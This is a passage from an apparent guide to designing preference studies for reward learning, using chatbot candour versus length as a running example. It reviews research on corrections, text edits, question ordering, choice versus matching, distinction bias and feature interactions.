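In the 12-person study described earlier, the explanation improved the learned reward only when the program weighted the demonstrations in this way. The researchers also tested asking for demonstrations with no guidance and having the robot first show the path it would currently take. Watching the robot did not help much, partly because people often misjudged which feature was the problem. Even so, five people preferred watching the robot, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. The workload was similar in all three conditions.

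The wording of the request unexpectedly led people to respond in opposite ways. Some took uncertainty about distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than they had without an explanation. Others moved as far away as they could. The average distance therefore barely changed, but the standard deviation across people rose from 0.062 with no guidance to 0.137 with the explanation. For distance from the person, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.099.

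Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name. That would work when the researchers have set the goal, as they did here. In a study of people's own values, a picture of the cup far from the laptop would lead participants toward an answer. A neutral request would be safer, such as "Show the closest distance you would accept."

### Learning from edits to text

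Most text edits come without an explanation, so researchers have used language models to guess the reason. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a model write a short description of the preference behind each edit, such as "bullet points", and use it when writing later replies. Users can read and change the description. However, the researchers note that one edit can reflect several preferences and often has more than one plausible explanation.

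Checking the guess against other writing by the same person can help. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, present a method called PROSE, which splits a description into parts such as "use emojis" and "use alliterations". A language model scores how well each part fits the person's other texts, from −2 to 2, and the program drops parts that score too low. PROSE also rewrites its description repeatedly until the text it produces resembles the person's own. It did 33% better than the method of Gao and colleagues, in tests where a language model played the user. (*PREDICT* (2024) used a similar approach for navigation as well as writing.)

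This check removes one-off accidents but not consistent confounds. If a person's edits for honesty nearly always shorten the text, "be brief" will fit their other samples as well as "be honest" does, and the program will keep both.

It therefore helps to break the edit itself into parts. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) define an atomic edit as the smallest change to a text that serves a single intention. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) similarly breaks up requests for changes, recording what each part refers to and how that thing should change. For example, a request for Australian addresses, no numbering and 100 entries becomes three requirements.

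Jeong and colleagues studied doctors' edits to medical notes drafted by a language model. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes in a collection of 30,000 patient visits contained information that could not be inferred from the model's inputs, such as a recent test result. A model trained on these edits may learn to invent test results, because its training data includes the results doctors added but not their sources.

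Because real edits of this kind are private, the researchers tested the idea on simulated edits to hospital summaries, based on summaries that clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits made three models cover more of what clinicians would include, but also made them less faithful to the patient's records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. The researchers then used a language model to label each atomic edit and undid those that the records didn't support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the original model's summary better supported than the raw-edit model's in eight cases. The model trained on filtered edits matched or beat the original in nine.

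Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected one clinician's personal preferences. A designer studying values needs a different filter, because they would want to keep those edits. Personal edits were also the hardest to identify. The labelling model agreed with experts on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, compared with 18 of 24 on whether it changed clinical content. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of the 25.

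### Making corrections cleaner

The most direct precaution is to start from an option that is wrong in only one respect, so that people have less reason to change anything else. For candour, this could be a reply that gives the right advice in a suitable tone and length but leaves out the disagreement among surgeons. In the robot study, people tilted the cup even when its angle was already right, so this precaution is not enough by itself. The designer also has to know what each person considers right, because Tom would lengthen a short reply whatever it said about surgeons.

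Restricting what people can change prevents more accidents. A robot's software can lock the arm's height and angle so that a push moves it only sideways. For text, the designer can let people add or remove statements of doubt while neutral filler keeps the length constant. Suppose they can choose zero, one or two such statements. The choice formula extends to several options by dividing each option's e^reward by the total:

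| Statements of doubt | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% |
| 1 | 24% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |

This kind of correction can also show how much candour is enough. If most people choose one statement, no single weight on candour will fit their answers, and the designer should estimate a separate score for each level. But the restriction rules out improvements the designer didn't foresee. A comment box and a "leave it as it is" button give people some freedom to respond outside the set options.

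If people need to edit freely, the designer can limit what the program learns from their edits. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps organise events by email, learns from edits to the format or style of its emails but ignores changes to content such as dates. A study of candour could record every edit but update only the weight on candour. This would keep the other weights from changing by accident, but the weight on candour would still change in response to edits that people made for other reasons.

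The last precaution is to confirm the inferred reason. Asking "Did you want the reply to be more candid?" invites people to agree, so it is better to test the atomic edits separately. If someone added a statement of disagreement and cut some reassurance, the program can build one version with only the addition and another with only the cut, then ask which is closer to what they wanted. Someone who mainly wanted a shorter reply will usually pick the second. To measure the value of candour itself, the designer can turn the correction into a contrast pair by undoing the cut, matching the lengths with filler and asking for a choice between the original and the more candid version.

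### When a choice is the better question

A choice is usually better than a correction when the designer already knows which value to measure. The update rule for corrections gives weights whose size depends on the learning rate and on how far the person moved the option, so a weight of 0.3 after a hard push may not reflect a stronger preference than 0.1 after a gentle one. Answers to contrast pairs give a weight relative to how consistently the person chooses, which is easier to interpret.

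Edits can give the same kind of evidence under a strong assumption. Misra and colleagues proved that pairs of original and edited texts follow the Bradley-Terry model if the likelihood of people editing one text into another, relative to the reverse edit, matches how much better the second text is. Even then, an edit is evidence about everything that differs between the two texts.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how much different kinds of answer can reveal about a reward in a simple simulated environment. They treated a correction as a comparison between two paths that start from the same place. With unlimited answers, comparisons ruled out more wrong weights than any other kind of answer, because they can pair any two paths. With only five answers, full demonstrations ruled out the most, because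 each one implies that many alternatives are worse. Comparisons still did better than corrections. The analysis assumes that people never make mistakes, so it leaves out accidental changes, which would count further against corrections.

People may also be unable to make the correction they want. In their later work, Merker and colleagues ask people for choices rather than new demonstrations, partly because the person has already struggled to control the neglected feature. Similarly, a patient may know which cataract reply they prefer but not know enough to write a true sentence about what surgeons disagree on.

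Existing drafts also influence what people write. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoided this by having their simulated users write each text without seeing the program's version, but the two texts then differ in many more ways, which makes it harder to isolate one value. Choosing between two finished replies requires no writing.

Corrections are more useful early on, when the designer doesn't know what people would change. A few dozen free edits to replies about cataracts might show that people keep adding advice on when to call a doctor, which was not on any list of features. Corrections can also help when people want something between the available options.

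In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) present a program that switches between approvals, corrections, rankings and other formats as it learns. It chooses a format by weighing what it has learned from each, how much effort each takes and how likely the person is to respond. They tested it only in simulation, with answers that were always accurate. The program also treats every action other than the person's correction as unacceptable. If someone steers the robot to the left of a vase, the program treats going right as wrong, although the person may have been happy with either. A choice between left and right, with an option to say that both are fine, would avoid that mistake.

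## Putting the questions in order

A designer who has written several candour pairs and several length pairs has to decide how to order them. Blocked order groups the questions by feature, while interleaved order mixes the features. The designer also has to decide whether questions that vary one feature should come before questions that vary two. Most of the evidence on ordering comes from experiments on how people learn categories, which have a different aim from a preference study.

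### What mixing does for learners

In a typical experiment, people study landscapes by 12 painters and then try to say who painted some new ones. They see all of one painter's landscapes in a row for half of the painters, and a mixture for the other half. Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 238 comparisons between blocked and mixed study from 59 papers, with 8,466 participants. Mixing raised scores on the later test by an average of 0.42 standard deviations (Hedges' g), so the average person who studied mixed examples did better than about 66% of those who studied blocked ones. The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the material:

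| Material | Average effect of mixing (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Photographs, such as birds | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| Words | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.14 |

Explanatory texts showed no clear effect. Chatbot replies are more like those texts than like paintings, so the overall average is a poor guide for a study of candour. That average may also be too high, since it fell to 0.29 when Brunmair and Richter corrected for studies that probably went unpublished. They warn that few studies used words, and that the tasks in those studies may explain the negative result better than the words themselves.

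Carvalho and Goldstone (2015), in *What you learn is more than what you see*, propose that either order can be better because people compare each example with the one before it. They look for differences when the two examples come from different categories, and for similarities when both come from the same category. Mixing should therefore help with categories that look alike, such as the work of similar painters. Blocking should help when members of a category look different and the learner has to find what they share. For example, people learned a French pronunciation rule better when they saw several words in a row that follow it.

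Brunmair and Richter's results support half of this account. Mixing helped more when the categories resembled each other, as Carvalho and Goldstone would expect. But it also helped more when the members of each category differed from one another, where blocking should have had the advantage. Brunmair and Richter describe both results as consistent with the account, although they had predicted the opposite of the second in their introduction.

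A contrast pair already does some of what mixing does, because it puts a candid reply next to a less candid one. The order of the questions affects comparisons between pairs. Suppose someone answers three candour pairs in a row, about swimming, car repairs and tax. The pairs have only one thing in common, that one reply admits doubt, so by Carvalho and Goldstone's account the person should soon start looking for that admission. If length pairs come in between, the person has to find the difference again each time.

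### From single to combined differences

According to variation theory, features should vary one at a time before they vary together. Ki, Ahlberg and Marton tested this in 2006 with a computer program that taught Cantonese words. One group of learners first met words that differed only in tone, then words that differed only in consonants and vowels, and then words that differed in both. The other group met words that differed in both from the start. Marton and Pang report that the first group learned better, but they give no scores or number of participants, so the result supports this order but doesn't show how much it matters.

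A larger experiment also supports this. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, had people learn where to drag a pirate on a screen when they saw a coloured shape. In one version, one feature determined the pirate's horizontal position and the other its vertical position. People trained on nine of the 25 combinations of colour and shape, then had to place the pirate for the other 16. About 75% of those who had seen only one feature change at a time during training could do this, compared with 34% of those who had seen both change together.

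The two groups had trained on different combinations, so Dekker and colleagues ran a second experiment in which only the order differed. When people saw all the changes in one feature before the changes in the other, 47 of 58 could place the new combinations. When the same kinds of examples came in random order, 36 of 60 could. These figures leave out people who failed to learn the training examples. In a second version of the task, based on angles and distances from the centre, the differences were smaller but in the same direction.

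Blocking worked better here, while mixing worked better in most of the painting experiments. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* uses neural networks to suggest why: blocking helps when a task follows a simple rule, and mixing helps when learners cannot find one. "One reply admits doubt" is a simple rule, unlike a painter's style, so this explanation slightly favours blocking for candour pairs.

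### Why the results may not transfer

All these experiments measure how well people can classify or place things after studying. A preference query has no later test. The designer needs each answer to reflect what the person wants when they give it, and the best order for learning may not be the best order for getting such answers.

*Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which the two aims conflicted. Patel and colleagues gave 48 fraction problems to 118 sixth graders, in blocked or mixed order. Pupils made fewer errors during practice with the blocked order, but did better on the later test with the mixed order. Errors in answering a query are more like errors during practice, so a designer who relied on the test scores might choose the wrong order.

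However, fewer errors during practice may not mean that people are thinking more clearly. Carvalho and Goldstone point out that giving the same response repeatedly is easier than changing it on every trial. In a block of fraction problems, repeating the last method gives the right answer. In a preference study, someone who has picked the candid reply four times may pick it a fifth time out of habit, and the designer would mistake the habit for a strong preference. Long blocks may also make people less attentive. In one experiment that Carvalho and Goldstone review, people who studied in blocks were less accurate on examples from later in the sequence than on earlier ones.

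People's preference for an order doesn't show that it works better. *Why do learners underutilize interleaving* reports that learners prefer blocking even when they need to tell similar categories apart, a task that mixing makes easier.

The better order also depends on whether the designer wants to learn people's considered judgement or predict their everyday reactions. Blocking suits considered judgement, because it should make candour easier to notice. For predicting everyday reactions, each person's answer to their first candour question may be more informative than their answer to the fifth.

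### Order effects in choice surveys

Survey researchers have studied more directly how answers change over a series of questions. In *The first time is the hardest*, Carlsson, Raun Mørkbak and Bøye Olsen (2010) asked people to make 16 choices between chicken breast fillets, with the last eight identical to the first eight. People answered more consistently the second time, mainly because their answers to the first question were so noisy. Their willingness to pay rose for two of the four features, but these changes were no longer significant once the researchers left out the first question. The researchers concluded that people had mostly been learning how the survey worked. They found no sign of fatigue, but comparing chatbot replies may be more tiring because they take longer to read than a short list of features.

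A later version of *The first time is the hardest* traces most of the noise to the first two questions and also finds that people's preferences about price changed. So at least some people may have been working out what they wanted as they answered.

The obvious remedy, a practice question, can act as an anchor, which is a reference point that affects later answers. *Learning how to choose* (2015) tested this in a water quality survey that gave groups different practice questions. The prices and features in the practice question changed how much people were willing to pay later, and there was little sign that practice had helped them learn. The study concludes that a practice question might do more harm than good, and that designers who use one should choose trade-offs that people would find plausible.

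Earlier questions of other kinds can also affect people's answers. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* found that the order of attitude questions in an online survey on climate change could affect how people later valued climate policies. In a study of candour, asking people whether they trust doctors before they make their choices could similarly affect those choices, so such questions should come last.

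None of these surveys compared blocked and mixed questions about the same features. They show that a question's position matters, but not whether a designer should put questions about candour and length in separate blocks or mix them.

### Order effects in reward learning

There is even less evidence from reward learning. No published experiment seems to have given people the same preference questions in different orders and compared the resulting reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists order, fatigue and anchoring as problems, but its evidence comes from other fields, including research on recommender systems.

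One reason for the gap may be that the standard method assumes the problem away. As *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) explains, the usual calculation treats a person's answers as independent of one another once the reward is known:

probability of all answers = probability of answer 1 × probability of answer 2 × …

Multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result, so the fitted weights cannot depend on the order of the answers. If the order affected how people answered, that effect would be hidden in the weights. Suppose Mira gives candour half her attention in the first half of a study and her full attention in the second. A program fitting all her answers together would estimate her weight on candour at about 0.74, although 0.5 fits the first half and 1 fits the second.

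Two recent papers question the assumption that preferences are stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes construct a preference while answering and sometimes answer without having one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state while they work could distort their answers and then affect the trained system.

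A small labelling study shows how such a change might look. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled writing from research papers as annoying or not. Without their knowledge, 80 items came up twice. One person gave the same label both times for 61 of these items, and the other for 67. One of the two labelled 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, done on a different day. Because the items came in random order, a change of this kind affected every group of papers about equally and did little harm to comparisons between them. A designer can protect comparisons between features by asking the questions in random order.

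### A schedule of twelve questions

The schedule below uses short blocks, which should make each difference easy to find without giving people much time to form a habit. It is for a designer who wants to know how people value candour and how much extra length they would accept for it.

| Question | Topic | Difference in (candour, length) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booking an eye test | (0, 0), different layout | Introduce the format |
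| 2–3 | Swimming and driving after cataract surgery | (1, 0) | Candour alone |
| 4–5 | Swimming and driving after cataract surgery | (0, 1) | Length alone |
| 6–7 | Car repair and a tax return | (1, 0) | Candour against a new background |
| 8 | Car repair | (0, 1) | Length against a new background |
| 9 | Same as the person's first candour question | (1, 0) | Check for drift |
| 10 | Eye drops after cataract surgery | (1, 1) | Candid reply is longer |
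| 11 | Flying after cataract surgery | (1, 2) | Candid reply is much longer |
| 12 | Exercise after cataract surgery | (1, −1) | Candid reply is shorter |

Question 1 is the orienting pair. The designer discards its result because a first answer tends to be noisy. Its two replies are the same length and neither expresses doubt, so the pair should not suggest how long or how candid a good reply is. The second answer may also be noisy, so the designer should check whether leaving it out changes the estimates.

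Questions 10 to 12 combine candour and length. For Mira, who likes candour and dislikes length, questions 10 and 11 are trade-offs. Someone who likes both features faces a trade-off only in question 12. The schedule needs both kinds of trade-off because people disagree about length.

The designer should counterbalance the order, which means giving different people different versions so that the position of a question does not always coincide with its content:

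- Half the people get the length questions before the candour questions in each part of the schedule.
- The program randomly decides which reply appears on the left, and switches the sides when it repeats a question.
- The topics rotate, so that swimming comes first for some people and driving for others.

Question 9 tests whether the series itself has changed people's answers. One person's changed answer means little, because people often change their answers anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 cases. People who picked their favoured reply 80% of the time would match their earlier choice at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

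The direction of the changes across many people is more informative. If a hundred people all had Mira's weights and answered afresh each time, about 39 would change their answer, with roughly equal numbers moving each way. If 28 moved towards the candid reply and only 11 moved away, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, and people may have learned from the earlier questions to look for candour. In practice, fewer people will change because some will remember their first answer. Asking question 9 on another day would reduce this effect of memory.

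### When to move on to trade-offs

In simulations by Merker and colleagues, learning stalled when the questions stayed on one feature for too long. But changing the instruction partway through might make the questions harder to answer or understand, which the researchers have not tested.

Five candour answers are too few to decide whether a person's answers agree well enough for them to move on. If passing required, for example, at least four of the five to favour the candid reply, Mira would pass only 59% of the time, and Tom, who doesn't care about candour, would pass 19% of the time. The people who passed would include many whose random errors happened to favour candour, so estimates based on their answers would be too high.

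A better rule is to test the questions on a pilot group, then give everyone in the main study the same schedule. The designer could ask about a hundred people questions 1 to 9, and follow question 9 by asking which reply admitted doubt. If fewer than nine in ten can tell, the designer should rewrite the pairs before adding any trade-offs. Otherwise, the next step is to compare how often people chose the candid reply on medical and non-medical topics. With a hundred people, gaps of up to about 14 percentage points between one question and another could easily be due to chance. A larger gap would mean that trade-offs about cataract surgery are weak evidence about other topics, so the designer should either limit the conclusions to medical advice or write trade-offs for each topic. These thresholds are rules of thumb that no experiment has tested.

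The designer can also use the main study to gather some of the missing evidence on blocking, by randomly assigning half the people to see questions 2 to 8 in a fully mixed order and leaving the rest of the schedule unchanged. If blocking raised attention to candour from half to full for people like Mira, about 290 candour answers per group would usually be enough to detect it. That takes about 60 people per group answering five candour questions each, or more if people's weights vary. The designer can combine the groups if their estimates are similar, but should report both estimates if they differ, because the mixed group is probably closer to how people respond when nothing has drawn their attention to candour.

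## Measuring trade-offs without distorting them

Mira's answers to the matched cataract pair show that she values candour, and how strongly relative to how consistently she chooses. But a chatbot also has to decide whether mentioning disagreement among surgeons is worth another sixty words. That decision requires an exchange rate, which is how much extra length Mira would accept for one more statement that something is unsettled.

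### Raising the cost until choices split evenly

The designer can find the exchange rate by making the candid reply longer until people choose it only half the time. At that point, the gain from candour equals the loss from length:

weight on candour × 1 + weight on length × extra length = 0

extra length = −(weight on candour) / (weight on length)

Mira's weights are (1, −0.5), so one statement of doubt balances two extra units of length, or 100 words. If she answered half as consistently, her fitted weights would be (0.5, −0.25), and the balance point would still be 100 words. The table shows how often each person chooses the candid reply as it gets longer.

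| Extra words in the candid reply | Mira | Tom | A group, half like each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| 50 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 100 | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| 150 | 38% | 82% | 60% |
| 200 | 27% | 88% | 57% |

Tom's choices split evenly at zero extra words because he places no value on candour. Someone who valued candour and also liked long replies would never reach 50% in this table, so the designer would have to make the candid reply shorter instead. Pooling the answers, as in the last column, makes length look as though it hardly matters, because Mira and Tom have opposite preferences about it. The designer should estimate a balance point for each person, or at least for groups of people with similar tastes.

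With 20 answers at each of the five lengths, the standard error of Mira's balance point is about 21 words. An adaptive version lengthens the candid reply each time she chooses it and shortens it each time she doesn't. Adapting the length barely improves precision if the designer already knows the right range, but it avoids many wasted questions if they don't.

A designer could also divide the weight from (1, 0) pairs by the weight from (0, 1) pairs. That works only if people answer both kinds of question equally consistently and the Bradley-Terry formula holds for one-feature pairs, which it would not in Shubatt and Yang's model. Using the balance point requires a weaker assumption, that people favor neither reply when the two are equally good.

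An even split can also come from someone with no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that standard choice models don't separate such people from those whose answers vary because they weigh real considerations differently each time. The other rows of the table help tell them apart, because Mira chooses the candid reply less often as it gets longer, whereas someone with no view would stay near 50% throughout.

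The amount of extra length in earlier questions can affect later answers. Simonson and Tversky (1992) proposed that people like an option more when its trade-off looks favourable beside the others on offer. Something similar could happen across questions, so that after several candid replies that add 200 words, one that adds 100 may seem short. The designer can start half the people with short additions and half with long ones, and see whether the two groups reach the same balance point.

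### Asking people to name the balance point

It would be quicker to show people the plain reply and ask how many extra words would make the candid one equally good. Psychologists call this matching, and it often gives a different answer from asking people to choose.

The best-known demonstration comes from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988). In one of its problems, described in Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), people compared two road safety programmes. The more expensive one, at $55 million, saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the more expensive one. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the more expensive programme.

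This is the prominence effect, in which the attribute people consider more important counts for more in a choice than in matching. Tversky and colleagues suggested that people choosing can take the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to do and to defend. Matching makes them think about amounts.

The road safety problem can't show an individual contradicting themselves, because different people did the two tasks. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) had the same people do both. In one scenario, about a thousand cancer patients needed treatment. One treatment killed 1% of them and cost a million Swedish kronor per patient. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. Later in the survey, they chose between the treatments at that cost. People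 who were truly indifferent should have split about evenly.

| Scenario | Swedish public choosing the safer treatment | Experts choosing the safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 1% risk of death | 90% of 660 | 81% of 107 |
| Slipped disc, 2% risk of paralysis | 94% of 844 | 86% of 113 |

Experience reduced the effect only slightly, even among experts from an international society for people who study or set priorities in health care. The researchers left out anyone who had not given the safer treatment a higher cost. In the cancer scenario, this removed nearly half of the 1,217 Swedish participants, many of whom were probably refusing to put a price on a life. The safer treatment also carried no risk, which may have made it unusually attractive. The study shows how many people favoured safety, but not how strongly. To measure this, Persson and colleagues suggest asking how much more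 the safer treatment would have to cost before people switched, which is the balancing method.

Matching has a second problem, which Slovic illustrates with an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose about equally often between a bet that was very likely to win 12 chips and one that was unlikely to win 79. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. This is probably because a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amount to be won. When some of the prizes were not money but items such as cinema passes, such reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A question that people have to answer with a number of words could similarly draw their attention to length.

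If people see candour as the more important value, both effects should make the exchange rate lower under matching than under choice. Mira might pick the candid reply when it is 80 words longer, yet say that 40 extra words is her limit. There is no special reason to treat either figure as the true one. Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* that ratings fell between the two methods, so a third method may give a third answer.

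The casino result doesn't seem to come from carelessness. Economists repeatedly tried to eliminate it with larger incentives and clearer instructions. According to Slovic, they succeeded only in markets where people made the same decisions many times, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. A study of people's values can't reproduce those conditions, since nobody loses money by being inconsistent about candour. The practical course is to use one method throughout, name it beside the result, and avoid comparing exchange rates from choices with those from matching.

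### Seeing two options together

Balancing relies on choices between two replies shown together, but chatbot users normally see one reply at a time. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people comparing options overestimate how much some differences will matter once they have only one of them.

In one study, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups saw one figure each.

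| Copies sold | Happiness, saw all four figures | Happiness, saw only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

The gap between 80 copies and 240 was 5.2 points among students who saw all the figures, but only 0.7 points between groups that each saw one. Comparison had the opposite effect on the gap between 0 and 80 copies, shrinking it from 5.0 points to 1.7. Hsee and Zhang's explanation is that someone who sees a single figure can tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good. Comparison therefore inflates differences of degree more than differences between good and bad. The effect vanished when they replaced sales with grades, which students can judge without a comparison.

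Another of their experiments involved a real trade-off. Students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of those given a choice, 65% chose to write about a failure and eat the larger chocolate. Other students got one option without knowing about the alternative. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41, and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. Those who ate the larger chocolate enjoyed it no more than the others enjoyed the smaller one, although people choosing on their behalf had expected a gap of 2.2 points.

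This experiment is also confounded, because the larger chocolate always came with the unhappy memory, which may have made it less enjoyable. The gap in overall happiness is still hard to dismiss, and Hsee and Zhang report the same pattern with noises and pictures. People chose a quieter noise with an ugly picture, but were happier with a louder noise and a picture of a cute baby.

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies with 824 people online. The poem study replicated, but the study of tasks involving 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words did not, and they describe the overall support as mixed. They did not repeat the chocolate study, which is the closest to a balancing question.

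The cataract replies' difference in length is one of degree. A patient who sees only a 79-word reply may not find it long, but the same reply looks long next to one of 29 words. If seeing the replies together doubled Mira's weight on length but didn't change her weight on candour, her balance point would fall from 100 words to 50. If it doubled both weights, the balance point would stay at 100. So singling out a difference can inflate the weight measured from a contrast pair without changing the exchange rate, as long as comparison inflates both weights by the same factor. Here it may well inflate the weight on length more, which would make candour look less valuable than it is.

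Candour is harder to classify. A patient who reads only the plain reply can't tell that surgeons disagree, so they may be satisfied with it even if they would want to know about the disagreement. Ratings of single replies are therefore a good check on whether people mind length, which they experience as they read, but a weaker check on whether they value being told something they would otherwise miss.

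The wording of a question can help people imagine the situation the designer cares about. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the question could shift people's preferences and improve the learned reward, although the effect varied between tasks. Hsee and Zhang expect predictions to improve as people get closer to imagining each option by itself. A designer could ask, "If you received only one of these replies, which would you want it to be?"

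### When a small difference decides the answer

Asking an AI judge to pick the better of two answers can make a slight difference look decisive. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models score each answer in a pair separately on a ten-point scale and also pick the better one. The average gap in score was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still picked winners, but on many questions with almost no gap in score, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

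A judge that consistently favours an irrelevant feature does more harm than an inconsistent judge, which mostly adds noise. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one model that judges speech gave a clip nearly the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, but in direct comparisons its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, far below an even split. Other judges did not consistently show this bias. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found more generally that AI judges were more likely to favour weaker answers with distracting features, such as assertiveness or extra length, when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately.

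These results come from models, and people may behave differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings on several qualities and agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them separately. The advantage was largest for overall judgements and for *yijing*, roughly the mood a painting evokes, which are hard to score against a written standard. Candour and kindness are arguably closer to *yijing* than to loudness in this respect. But agreement doesn't rule out distortion, since experts will also agree if they all overreact to the same visible difference.

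Designers still have good reason not to go back to questions in which everything varies. People simplify those questions by ignoring some of the differences, as the Dutch health survey found, and what they ignore may be important. When Hosking and colleagues related people's overall ratings of chatbot replies to the faults in them, factual errors and self-contradictions counted for less than they should have. In a question with many differences, whatever is easiest to notice gets extra weight, and the designer may not know what that is. In a balancing question, candour and length are both easy to see, and the designer can test whether either gets too much weight. Balancing questions also suit people who dislike focusing on one feature, like the participant in the robot study who preferred to balance several.

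### Preferences that form during the questions

A question can distort people's exchange rate between two values only if they had one before being asked. Slovic argues that they often don't, especially when a decision is complex or unfamiliar, as with surgery. People then construct a preference on the spot by relying on the most prominent attribute, ignoring differences that seem inessential or looking for a reason they can defend. In a study he describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a price on each. In 41% of cases, they chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. He attributes this to the nobler reasons for choosing clean air and the familiar prices of computers. Similarly, admitting uncertainty may be easier to defend than saving a reader twenty seconds.

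Slovic and two co-authors concluded that people who design surveys about environmental values work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They recommended helping people work through their values openly and systematically. For a study of candour, that could mean explaining beforehand what surgeons disagree about and how much more time and attention a longer reply takes to read, then letting people revise their answers. Those answers would be considered judgements that the study helped to form, so it would be wrong to present them as what people already wanted.

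Simon and colleagues (2008) found that shifts in preference during a decision had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A few balancing questions are therefore less likely to permanently change what someone wants, but the exchange rate they produce may hold only for that session. To check, the designer can repeat the questions after a break or on another day. If Mira's balance point moves from 100 words to 40, an AI system shouldn't rely on either figure without finding out why.

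### When one value depends on another

An exchange rate measured on one kind of text may be wrong for another. Readers want conciseness more in a summary than in a story, so a system that applied the weight measured on summaries to all text would write stories that were too short. A weighted sum also leaves out interactions between features, where the value of one depends on the level of the other.

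A designer who wants to know whether candour is worth as much in long replies as in short ones needs four versions of the cataract reply. The table gives their rewards for Mira if the two values add together, with the short, plain reply set to zero.

| | Short | 50 words longer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | −0.5 |
| Candid | 1 | 0.5 |

Candour adds 1 in each column, so Mira should choose the candid reply 73% of the time whether both replies are short or both are long. The designer asks both questions and converts the results to log-odds, which under the Bradley-Terry model equal the difference in reward:

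log-odds = ln(share choosing candid / share choosing plain)

interaction = log-odds for the long pair − log-odds for the short pair

If people like Mira choose the candid reply 73% of the time in the short pair but only 55% in the long pair, the log-odds are 1 and 0.2, and the interaction is −0.8. The bottom right cell is then −0.3 instead of 0.5. Perhaps people miss the statement of doubt in a long reply. If candour keeps losing value at this rate as length increases, the balance point is about 38 words instead of 100, and multiplying out the separate weights would badly mislead the designer. Reliably detecting an interaction of this size takes about 110 answers to each pair, and detecting an interaction half as large takes roughly four times as many.

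The same test works across backgrounds. The designer compares a short summary with a long one and a short story with a long one, then subtracts the log-odds of choosing the short version in one pair from the log-odds in the other. An interaction requires the gap between the two options to change with the background, so it isn't enough to find that people score everything higher on one background. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who listened to chatbot replies scored them about 7 points higher than the users who had originally received them, while people who read the replies scored them about the same as those users did. If listening adds 7 points to both replies in a pair, the choice between them doesn't change.

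Lower consistency can look like an interaction. If people read long replies carelessly, they will choose the candid one closer to half the time even though they value candour just as much. Balance points help separate the two explanations because carelessness that affects both features equally cancels out of the exchange rate. The designer can measure how many extra words people accept for a statement of doubt when both replies start short, then repeat the measurement with longer replies. If the number stays the same, carelessness is the more likely explanation.

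Testing every combination is impractical, since ten features form 45 pairs. A sensible test concentrates on the backgrounds where the system will work and on combinations where there is reason to expect an interaction. If the test finds one, the designer can fit separate weights for each background or add a term to the reward that multiplies the two features.

### Values that change when separated

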